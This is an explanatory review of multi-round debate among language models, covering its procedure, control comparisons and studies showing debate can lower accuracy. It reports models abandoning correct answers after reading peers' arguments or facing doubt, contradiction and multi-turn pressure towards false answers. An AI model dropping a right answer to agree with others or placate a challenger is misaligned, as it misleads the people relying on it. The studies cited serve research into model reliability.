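# How debate among language models can lower accuracy: doubt on easy questions and errors all the models share

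## What is multi-round debate among language models, and what is it meant to do?

Multi-round debate is a way to get one answer from several language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and responds again, for a set number of rounds. The final answer is usually decided by vote. The debate runs entirely through ordinary prompts, so the models don't need retraining. Researchers took up the method in 2023, hoping to reduce factual and reasoning errors. But a model may abandon a correct answer to an easy question after reading the others, and a mistake that all the models make may end up with unanimous support.

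Each participating model is called an *agent*. Several agents may be copies of the same model, and in most of the early work they all are. Copies can still disagree, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question.

### The procedure, step by step

Many later experiments copy the debate procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023). Each agent first answers the question independently and explains its reasoning. A program then pastes the other agents' full responses into a new prompt for each agent, with a request for an updated answer. On multiple-choice questions, each agent is told to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine its own solution as well as theirs. The next round repeats this step with the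 updated responses. After the last round, the most frequent answer among the agents becomes the final answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write this compactly. Let $q$ be the question and $l_i$ the language model behind agent $i$. The response of agent $i$ in round $t$ is $g_i^t$, and

$$g_i^0 \sim l_i(P_{\text{start}}(q)), \qquad g_i^t \sim l_i(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\, o_i^t,\, g_i^{t-1})).$$

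$P_{\text{start}}$ and $P_{\text{debate}}$ are the two prompts, $o_i^t$ is the set of the other agents' responses from the previous round, and $\sim$ marks the random draw. Agents give their first answers in *round 0*, before seeing any others, and first answer after reading the others' responses in round 1. Du and colleagues count the first answers as a round, so their "two rounds" are rounds 0 and 1 here.

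In an invented example, agents A, B and C are asked which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours. In round 0, A answers Jupiter and gives that figure. B answers Mercury, reasoning that it orbits the Sun in only 88 days. C answers Saturn, with a rotation time of about ten and a half hours. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie.

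In round 1, C's prompt contains A's figure, which is lower than C's own, and C changes its answer to Jupiter. A stays with Jupiter and B with Mercury. In round 2, B's prompt contains two responses that cite rotation times in favour of Jupiter. B drops Mercury, because 88 days is the length of Mercury's year, not its day. In the final vote, all three choose Jupiter. B and C each made a *wrong-to-right flip*, a change from an incorrect answer to a correct one between rounds. The opposite change is a *right-to-wrong flip*.

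Debate designs vary. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. The field had still drifted towards one pattern, in which every agent reads every other agent's response word for word and a vote decides the final answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes two common alternatives to the vote: using a judge or requiring the agents to reach consensus. Some designs mix models from different developers.

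"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI research. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate before a judge as a way to supervise powerful AI systems. The debaters try to persuade the judge, and experimenters typically assign each side an answer to defend. In multi-round debate, agents have no assigned sides and can switch to any answer at any time.

### Why exchange should remove errors

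A careful person checks an exam answer by solving the problem with two methods, trusting the result if they agree and rechecking the steps if they don't. Du and colleagues apply this idea to language models, using copies of a model in place of the separate methods. The copies tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain, even though each rated its confidence high when asked directly. Disagreement can therefore reveal a doubtful answer that a single copy would state as if it were certain. Each copy can then use the others' reasoning to look for the faulty step.

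Debate seemed to work better when agents shared their reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 63.0% when agents saw only one another's final answers and 71.1% when they also saw the reasoning.

An exchange could even produce an answer that no agent had started with. On the sum 8 + 14×15 + 20 − 3×26, three agents opened with 236, −214 and 210, then all gave the correct answer, 160. But their opening answers contradicted one another. If all three had opened with 236, nothing in the exchange would have indicated an error.

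### What the original experiments found

These results are now dated. Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with three agents and one exchange after round 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a hundred questions per task. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
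| One agent that rechecks its answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Vote over six first answers | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Several agents, each rechecking alone | 76.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 84.0 | 71.1 |

Debate has the highest score in every column. (The paper's main results put it at 85.0 on GSM8K, a point higher than in this table.) Debate also raised the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists from 66.0% to 73.8%, and GPT-4's score on MMLU from 82% to 88%.

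With a hundred questions per task, the margins of error are about two to six points, so a lead of three or four points over the vote is weak evidence on its own. But debate beat the vote on three separate samples of GSM8K questions, by four, five and eight points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Debate probably helped for that model and those prompts, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

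Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. The wording of the prompt also affected how readily the agents agreed. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 agents reached 96.1% consensus after three rounds when the prompt gave more weight to the other agents' opinions, compared with 92.3% when the wording was more cautious. Accuracy was lower with the prompt that produced quicker agreement.

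The other remark concerns facts the model was sure of, meaning that many copies of it all gave the same answer. The researchers found it "very difficult" to make an agent change its opinion on these facts, but they gave no number. If this held generally, debate would be unlikely to lower accuracy on questions a model knows well. But copies can also agree on a wrong answer, and debate would then be unlikely to correct it.

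### Three comparisons

In a debate, several agents answer a question, each agent reads the others' text and gets another attempt, and a vote picks the final answer. To learn whether the reading helps, an experimenter has to compare debate with a method that includes everything except the reading.

The weakest comparison is with a *single agent* that answers once. It measures what the whole package gains over ordinary use of the model, and it cannot credit the exchange with any of that gain. Suppose each of three agents is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is

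$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Without reading each other's work, the agents as a group score more than eight points higher than a single agent. An experiment that reported only "single agent 70%, debate 78%" would therefore not show that the exchange had any effect.

A *majority vote* takes the most frequent round-0 answer. Comparing debate with this vote separates the effect of the later rounds from the benefit of asking several times. A fair comparison also gives the vote about as much compute as the debate, so Du and colleagues gave it six first answers to match three agents answering twice. On arithmetic, debate scored 14.8 points higher than a single agent, and the vote alone accounted for 8.0 of those points. The later *Debate or Vote* (2025) goes further and attributes most of debate's gains to the vote.

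The effect that remains after that comparison still combines the influence of other agents with the effect of being asked again, which alone can change an agent's answer. In the table, a single GPT-3.5 agent that had to double-check its MMLU answers fell from 63.9% to 57.7%, with no other agent involved. Both figures have margins of around five points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the example shows why other agents may not have caused a right-to-wrong flip during a debate. For this reason, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a round in which agents are asked again without peers.

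*Reflection* is the control that separates the two effects. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), each agent in this control answers the same questions for the same number of rounds as in debate and receives the same messages, but without the other agents' responses. Any difference between debate and reflection therefore comes from reading those responses. The rechecking groups in the table are a rougher control, because their prompt not only leaves out the other responses but also asks the agent to double-check. Debate still scored four to six points higher than they did, which is the best evidence in the original paper that the exchange itself helped.

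### Easy questions and shared errors

A question is *easy* for an agent if the agent, working alone, answers it correctly nearly every time it is asked. One correct answer does not establish this, because an agent that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. An agent that gives up a correct answer during debate may therefore have lost only a lucky guess, rather than an answer it reliably gets right.

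Debate can fail on easy questions by persuading an agent to abandon a correct answer. In the planets example, A might name Jupiter 99 times in 100 when asked alone. In round 0, A and C answer Jupiter and B answers Mercury, so a vote would be correct. A then reads B's fluent paragraph about Mercury's speed and switches. Mercury now wins two to one, so debate has made the group's answer wrong. If A switched because another agent held the answer, and not because B's reasons were better, the switch is a case of *conformity*.

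Du and colleagues give a real example of the same kind of loss, though it is unclear whether the question was easy for the model. In the question, a concertgoer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One agent correctly answered 40, while the other took 20% off 48 and rounded to 38. After one exchange both answered 38, and another round did not change their answers.

A *shared error* is a wrong answer that all or most of the agents give before they exchange responses. If A, B and C all answer Mercury in round 0, each then reads two responses that agree with its own. A majority vote would also give the wrong answer, so debate need not be less accurate than voting here. But it fails to correct the error, which was its purpose, and if one agent started with the right answer, the exchange may lead it to switch to the wrong one.

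Asking more copies of a model does not correct the errors they share. When Du and colleagues raised the number of voters from six to fifty, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 75.0% to 92.0%, as expected if the errors were scattered, but accuracy on MMLU stayed at 67.0%. This is probably because, on most of the questions the vote got wrong, the wrong answer was the one the model gives most often. The problem can be measured by the number of *effective independent voters*, which is how many independent voters would correct errors as well as a given group of correlated ones, so three agents that always make the same mistakes count as one.

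The original paper also has an example of a shared error in debate. The agents had to work out how many socks and dishes two people own together. The correct answer is 180, the sum of four quantities, but both agents added only three of them and got 120. Each then endorsed the other's solution for two more rounds.

When all agents end on the same wrong answer, the debate looks from outside like a successful one. The share of questions on which this happens is the rate of *wrong unanimity*. Du and colleagues did not report this rate, but their figures allow a rough lower bound. On MMLU, 89.2% of debates ended in consensus, and accuracy was 71.1%. If consensus means that all the agents agreed, at least 18% of questions ended in unanimous error, even assuming that every correct answer was unanimous.

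## On which questions does debate lower accuracy?

Debate lowers accuracy when right-to-wrong flips outnumber wrong-to-right flips. The balance depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with, because agents can only lose right answers and only repair wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before the exchange, $d$ the share of those right answers that turn wrong, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that turn right. Accuracy after the debate is

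$$a + (1-a)\,r - a\,d,$$

so debate raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{r}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 3% and $r$ is 30%. If half the answers start out right, debate corrects 15 of every 100 answers and makes 1.5 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises by 13.5 points. If 95% start out right, debate corrects only 1.5 and makes 2.85 wrong, so accuracy falls by 1.35 points. At these rates, debate lowers accuracy when more than about 91% of answers start out right.

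This example assumes that $d$ and $r$ stay fixed as the questions get easier. Agents may be harder to talk out of a right answer when the question is easy, as an informal remark by Du and colleagues suggests. If $d$ fell to 1% at a starting accuracy of 95%, debate would add about half a point. The repair rate could fall too, since the few questions a model gets wrong on an easy test may be the ones where all its copies make the same mistake. The formula explains why a small loss rate matters on easy questions, but the two rates there have to be measured.

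### Loss and repair rates by task

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 7,300 debates and similar multi-agent tasks. The researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B (the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters). Most groups had three, five or seven agents. For each non-coding task, the researchers recorded whether the majority was right in round 0 and whether the final answer was right. Their figures are enough to calculate $d$ and $r$ for the majority answer. All numbers in the table are percentages.

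| Task | Right before | Right after | Right majorities lost ($d$) | Wrong majorities repaired ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 70.5 | 61.5 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| MMLU | 54.3 | 66.0 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 41.3 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 42.4 |
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | 36.8 | 47.7 | 5.4 | 20.3 |
| MuSiQue (longer chains of facts) | 21.1 | 35.6 | 8.3 | 20.6 |

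Accuracy fell only on ethics, mainly because the debates there overturned about one right majority in six and repaired only one wrong majority in nine. Ethics also had the highest starting accuracy, so the result resembles the invented example, but with MMLU's rates of overturning and repair, a group that started at 70.5% would have gained almost seven points.

A likely explanation is that moral judgements give agents little to check. On FinQA an agent can redo a calculation, and on HotpotQA it can look for a missing fact. The ethics questions ask for one of two labels, and it is easy to write a fluent case for either. The roles assigned to some of the ethics groups, including a "Deontologist" and a "Consequentialist", probably weren't the cause. They might have encouraged argument for its own sake, but final accuracy averaged 61.5% both with and without them. The evidence on ethics is also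 narrow despite the number of debates, because the different set-ups normally reused the same sample of 100 questions.

The repair rates probably overstate how much debate helps. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with lettered options, the same calculation gives a majority accuracy of 7.2% before the exchange and 63.0% after it. Guessing would score well above 7.2%. About half of the MedQA debates contained at least one response with no definite answer, so some of the "repairs" may be groups giving their first usable answer. Others may be due to document access, since retrieval tools cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%.

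### Ten groups of small models

The best-known evidence that debate can do harm comes from Wynn and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Groups of three agents debated for two rounds after round 0. The researchers drew 100 random questions from each of three tasks: MMLU, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

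The three models differed widely in ability. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on CommonSenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. On the same benchmarks, Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The next table compares the majority vote in round 0 with the vote after debate.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
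| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
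| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonSenseQA, seven on MMLU, and four on GSM8K. The three copies of GPT-4o-mini lost only 0.8 points on CommonSenseQA, where the before and after figures each have a standard error of about two points. Even the larger drops on that task are less than two standard errors if the votes before and after debate count as independent samples. That test is too strict, because both votes are on the same questions. Ten drops out of ten are also unlikely to be luck, although the groups share models and so aren't ten separate experiments. It is credible that debate lowers accuracy on CommonSenseQA, but the size of the drop is uncertain and may be close to zero for GPT-4o-mini.

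Even the best of these models got a quarter of the CommonSenseQA answers wrong, so the questions weren't easy for them. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation of doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent that starts with the official answer could move to another defensible one, and the experiment would count that as a change from right to wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from questions that have no single clear answer.

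The largest losses in the table didn't occur where starting accuracy was high. One Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU. Their debates must have overturned at least 30% of the correct majority answers, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. The three copies of GPT-4o-mini rose from 94.0% to 94.4% on GSM8K, although the invented example would predict a loss at that starting accuracy. In this experiment, the models' ability and the type of task mattered more than the number of answers that were correct before debate.

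Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. Most agents that began with a wrong answer stayed wrong. Among all agents that switched between right and wrong answers, more went from right to wrong than the reverse. Right-to-wrong switches were more common in the second round of debate than in the first, so some agents that kept a right answer through the first round gave it up when the disagreement continued.

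The researchers then tried a prompt that promised agents a fixed payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise their total. They hoped this would make agents care less about agreeing with one another. It didn't significantly reduce how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often. The prompt gave them no new information about which answer was right.

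### Right answers are at risk when agents disagree

In the same experiment, an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely the more agents agreed with it. This is a reason to expect $d$ to be lower on easy questions, at least among copies of one model. Suppose three copies each get a question right 99% of the time and their errors are independent. An agent with the right answer then has a 2% chance of seeing a wrong answer from at least one of the others. If the other two agents are instead weaker models that each get the question right half the time, the chance is 75%. So a question that is easy for one agent can still produce disagreement if the others often get it wrong.

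The results for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral fit this account. On MMLU, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with three GPT-4o-mini agents, fell by 2.0 when a Mistral agent replaced one of them, and fell by 7.0 when Mistral agents replaced two. The order was the same on the other two tasks, but the differences were smaller, and many were within the margin of error. Llama agents didn't have this effect. Accuracy rose on both MMLU and GSM8K when one GPT-4o-mini agent debated two Llama agents, probably because the stronger agent could correct a majority that was often wrong.

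Mixing a strong model with weaker ones can also lower accuracy before the agents read each other's answers. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents scored 65.8% in the round 0 vote and 58.8% after debating. The weaker voters therefore account for 16.8 points of the loss and the debate for 7.0.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found accuracy losses on a task where persuasion should have less influence. Three agents judged whether a student's answer was correct, using a prompt that included the reference answer. If all three agreed in round 0, the debate ended. Otherwise they criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. The debaters were open-weight models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and each set-up covered 64,824 judgements on mathematics, science and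 general reasoning questions.

In all seven main set-ups, the debate scored 0.69 to 3.29 points lower than its strongest member did alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, and a single copy scored 87.81%. In 35–40% of the cases where these agents disagreed at first, the others' wrong reasoning swayed the agent with the correct verdict.

Groups that were unanimously right in round 0 stayed right only because the rules ended the debate there, so this experiment can't show whether agents that agree would keep a right answer through further discussion. It also doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because it compares the groups with a single judge rather than with a vote on the same three first verdicts. In the mixed groups, weaker members may have lowered the score before the debate began. In the groups of copies, two of the three agents ran at settings that made their output more random,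 which could also have lowered accuracy.

A larger model was much better at keeping its right answers. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) groups questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, by how many of four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents were right at first. When three or four were right at first, 98.4% of the agents' answers were right after ordinary debate. When two were right, 93.4% of the final answers were right, so the agents with the correct solution usually convinced the others. When at most one was right, 7.6% of the final answers were right. Few questions began with an even split, so the 93.4% is based on a small sample.

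AIME is hard overall, but the model can probably solve a question fairly reliably if at least three of four agents get it right. At most 1.6% of the final answers to such questions were wrong. This result may not hold for factual questions, because an agent can check a step in a proof more easily than a remembered date.

### Why longer debates end with more wrong answers

Longer debates produce correct answers less often. Pitre and colleagues found that 82.1% of debates that ended after one round produced a correct answer, compared with 46.4% of those that continued. They count the first answers as a round, so agents in a one-round debate agreed in their first answers and never read one another's responses.

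Agents tend to agree at once on easy questions and disagree on hard ones, and the debate continues while they disagree. Longer debates are therefore more often about hard questions, which the agents would often have got wrong anyway, so the difference does not show that the extra rounds caused the errors.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the questions are easy, with each of three agents right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 50% of the time. Assume there are only two possible answers, errors are independent, and reading the other responses never changes an agent's answer. The agents agree immediately on 55% of the questions and are right on 89% of those. On the rest, most of which are hard, the majority vote is right only 57% of the time. The "long" debates are therefore 32 points less accurate, even though debate changed no answers.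 Pitre and colleagues suggest that immediate agreement often means a question is easier or clearer.

Their other results suggest that the exchange was not harmful overall. Across the six non-coding tasks, the majority was right on 38.7% of questions in round 0, and the final answer was right on 55.8%. Debates that ended in round 0 can't have contributed to this gain, so it must have come from the longer ones. Some of it may be an artefact of missing first answers, as on MedQA, but accuracy also rose on four of the other five tasks.

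To test whether length itself lowers accuracy, an experimenter has to set the number of rounds in advance instead of letting the agents stop when they agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes such a test on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly when there were more rounds before the vote. The drop was much smaller than the difference between short and long debates in the larger study, which suggests that the difficulty of the questions explains most of that difference.

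### What is known about easy questions

Comparisons between easier and harder tests give mixed results. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) first tried the original debate prompt on open-weight models and found little improvement. Agents often dropped a correct answer and copied a confident wrong one. With three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened in 28% of debates.

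The researchers then wrote a stricter prompt that required each agent to say why its own answer might be wrong and to identify a flaw, or a step it couldn't verify, in two other responses. An agent could change its answer only if it added a new step of reasoning. They tested groups of three agents on GSM8K and on GSM-Plus, a harder set of similar problems. For the five largest of their six models, debate beat a single agent by an average of 5.6 points on GSM-Plus but only 0.8 points on GSM8K.

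The gain was smaller on the easier test, as the formula predicts when fewer answers need repair. But accuracy didn't fall there, even for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 92.8% on GSM8K. That model also gained 3.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where it started at 90.3%. The only drop was 0.7 points, for the smallest model on the same science questions. Since the comparison is with a single agent, some or all of these gains could come from voting, which might be masking a loss from the exchange.

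*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also reports gains across difficulty levels, this time on logical reasoning problems. Debate raised the group's accuracy within each task, and groups that started with higher accuracy were more likely to finish with the right answer. This is some evidence that debate does not always lower accuracy on easy questions, although agents can check one another's steps in logic problems, as they can in competition mathematics.

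Debate can also lower accuracy substantially on hard questions. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with isolated self-correction, a control much like reflection, on difficult MMLU subjects. A Qwen model did worse with debate on every subject, by 2.8 points in professional accounting and 12.5 points in college physics. Ministral-3-8B's largest loss was 6.7 points, in college mathematics, and its score on formal logic did not differ. Across all three models in the study, the most severe drops were in college physics. According to the paper, this happens because multi-step calculations are fragile, so one confident mistake can spread to the other agents.

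*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) most directly suggests that easy questions are vulnerable. In one example, five agents based on Qwen3-4B moved towards a wrong answer over two rounds on a problem from MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. Accuracy on the set also fell as debate went on, and wrong responses were longer than right ones. The researchers suspect that the model often recalls the correct answers to these relatively easy problems, and that longer arguments then lead it away from them. Comparing response lengths can't confirm this hypothesis. *Debate or Vote* also found a drop in accuracy on arithmetic.

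None of these experiments measures how easy each question is for the model. A model that scores 94% on a test might answer every question correctly 94% of the time, or it might always answer 94% of the questions correctly and always miss the rest. Debate could affect those two cases very differently. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask an agent the same question many times alone, then put it in a debate and count how often its answer changes. No published study appears to have done this with sets of factual questions such as SimpleQA or TriviaQA. The claim that debate is particularly harmful on easy questions therefore rests on the formula and on indirect evidence. The clearest measured losses come from small models, and they occur on hard questions as well.

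## Why does a model come to doubt an answer it had right?

If every agent is right in round 0, each one then reads only responses that agree with its own. Debate can lower accuracy from there only if an agent gives a wrong answer in a later round. This can happen because the agent's new answer is sampled at random, because a weaker agent was right by luck, because an agent's role is to object, or because the prompt asks for an updated answer, which suggests that the first was wrong. Such a prompt can make a model drop a right answer even when no other agent is present.

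### Random variation and weaker agents

By chance, a model will sometimes miss a question it usually gets right. Suppose three agents are each right 99% of the time and answer afresh in every round. After a unanimous right start, the chance that at least one of them is wrong in round 1 is

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 3.0\%,$$

and over two rounds it is 5.9%. For agents that are right 90% of the time, the figures are 27% and 47%. These are probably too high for a real debate, because each agent sees its own earlier answer and two others that support it.

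Some models' answers vary much more than others'. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o answered each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond three times, with the same prompt and no peers. Two answers to the same question disagreed 22.4% of the time. The study's standard temperature, which controls randomness, was zero, so even the least random setting doesn't guarantee a stable answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 21% of 4,900 questions, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Copies of the small Llama-3-8B disagreed on only 1.4%, though copies can agree on a wrong answer.

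A weaker agent can also disagree on questions that a stronger one finds easy, as Mistral probably did alongside GPT-4o-mini. Unanimous first answers do little to prevent this, because if the weaker agent was only guessing among four options and guesses again in round 1, it will be wrong three times in four.

### An agent whose role is to object

Some designs create dissent on purpose. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) uses two agents with assigned sides and a judge. This is not multi-round debate in the sense used so far, but it shows what happens when an agent has to argue against an answer regardless of its merits.

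The task was to decide whether one statement in a persuasive essay supports another, attacks it, or has no direct relation to it. In an invented example, "Uniforms cost less than fashionable clothes" supports "Schools should require uniforms". The task requires judging a text rather than recalling a fact, and none of the systems was very accurate.

A "manager" agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, first estimated the probability of each label. Two more Flash agents then debated for two rounds, each arguing for one of the two most likely labels, and a judge running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcript and chose a label. One debater therefore always opposed the manager's first choice. The researchers also tried a *confidence gate*, which accepted the manager's label without debate if its estimated probability was above a threshold.

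They tested 2,407 pairs of statements from 80 essays. The table gives two F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's cases that the system finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. Macro F1 counts all three labels equally, although only 42 pairs were attacks. Weighted F1 weights each label by how common it is.

| Confidence below which pairs went to debate | Pairs debated | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
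|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| 0.60 | 286 | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| 0.70 | 332 | 0.585 | 0.672 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 | 0.571 | 0.680 |
| 0.80 | 1,184 | 0.570 | 0.678 |
| All pairs debated | 2,407 | 0.561 | 0.664 |

With the threshold at 0.70, debate improved 84 labels and worsened 48. With no threshold, it improved 249 and worsened 236. If both counts come from the same debates, the 2,075 cases where the manager was more confident account for 165 of the improvements and 188 of the errors. Debate therefore helped on balance where the manager was unsure and did slightly more harm than good elsewhere. The difference is hard to attribute to chance, although the researchers chose the threshold on the same pairs they used for the test, which exaggerates the difference.

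The exact threshold matters less than it appears from the table. Macro F1 falls sharply between 0.70 and 0.75, but weighted F1 rises. The fall comes from the attack label, which has 42 pairs, so a few of them can change the score a lot.

Baba and Chudziak also sorted the results by the manager's "confidence margin". They don't define the term, but it is probably the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. Below a margin of 0.6, debate produced 54 improvements and 41 errors. Above 0.8, 62% of the 49 label changes were for the worse. These numbers are small. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five below 0.6 and about one time in seven above 0.8.

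The researchers' explanation is that the manager was usually right when it was confident, and one debater then misled the judge with a superficially plausible counterargument. This may well be true, but they didn't test it. Debate would be more likely to lower accuracy on confident cases even if the judge were no easier to mislead there, because those cases contain fewer wrong labels to correct. The judge was also told to choose "no relation" when neither side gave enough grounds, so some of its errors may have had little to do with a persuasive argument.

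Reading four turns of argument gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, no overall benefit. It scored 0.578 on macro F1 with the label definitions but no debate, and 0.561 when it judged a debate on every pair. Its weighted F1 was almost the same, at 0.666 without debate and 0.664 with it. The best gated version scored 0.585 on macro F1, 0.007 higher than Pro alone, but the researchers didn't test that difference for significance.

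### A prompt that asks for another answer

Ordinary debate prompts ask for an updated answer even when all the agents agree. An agent could take the request as a sign that something was wrong with its first answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured this by showing GPT-4o an earlier answer to each GPQA-Diamond question, with no peers and no reasoning. One prompt asked it to answer again and the other to reconsider.

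GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and nearly twice as many, 16.7%, when asked to reconsider. Only the final instruction differed, so its wording explains the gap of about eight points (95% interval 4.4 to 11.6). Separate first answers disagreed more often than either rate, 22.4% of the time, probably because a model that sees an earlier answer is more likely to repeat it.

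Answers changed more often on harder questions. On MMLU-Pro questions where its copies had disagreed, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers when it reconsidered them alone, and 452 of those changes were from right to wrong. In the same kind of test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so no single correction for this effect will work for every model.

### How often models drop a right answer when challenged

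A direct challenge is a stronger version of the same hint. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They followed up each answer in separate trials, once by expressing mild doubt and once by saying flatly that the answer was wrong. Neither follow-up gave a reason or offered another answer. In the table, "lost" means a right answer became wrong, and "repaired" means a wrong answer became right.

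| Model | Right at first | Lost after doubt | Repaired after doubt | Lost after contradiction | Repaired after contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers after a follow-up that expressed mild doubt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its right answers after one that flatly contradicted it. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all of its right answers in both tests. The study has no control that just asks the question again, so some of the smaller losses may be random variation. Random variation can't plausibly explain the large losses, because the two follow-ups started from the same first answers and produced very different results.

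These rates aren't necessarily fixed traits of the models. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) also tested GPT-5.2, using 700 factual multiple-choice questions. They challenged each right answer eight times in one conversation, with follow-ups that ranged from expressing simple doubt to suggesting a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.2 gave way at least once on only 13% of the questions it had right. The questions were different in kind, and the model started out more accurate on them (82%, compared with 66.5% in the other study), but the gap between the two studies is still large.

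Their experiment covered nine *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave up its answer at least once on about 5% of the questions it had right, GPT-5.1 on 6%, DeepSeek-R1 on 40% and Claude-4.5 on 52%. In many of these cases, the model returned to the right answer later in the conversation. In a debate, though, the final vote could come before an agent has done so.

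Averaged over the eight challenges, seven of the nine reasoning models were right 95.0% to 98.9% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, was right 91.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude-4.5 were right less often than GPT-4o, although DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on a measure that gives a larger penalty for losing a right answer early. As a group, reasoning models seem to keep right answers more often, but with large exceptions. This doesn't show that reasoning is the cause, because these models also differ from GPT-4o in age and training.

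Small models do much worse, even on facts they appear to know. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 factual questions, some from TriviaQA, and kept only those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then applied up to four turns of growing pressure towards a specific false answer. Each model abandoned between 52% and 96% of its right answers.

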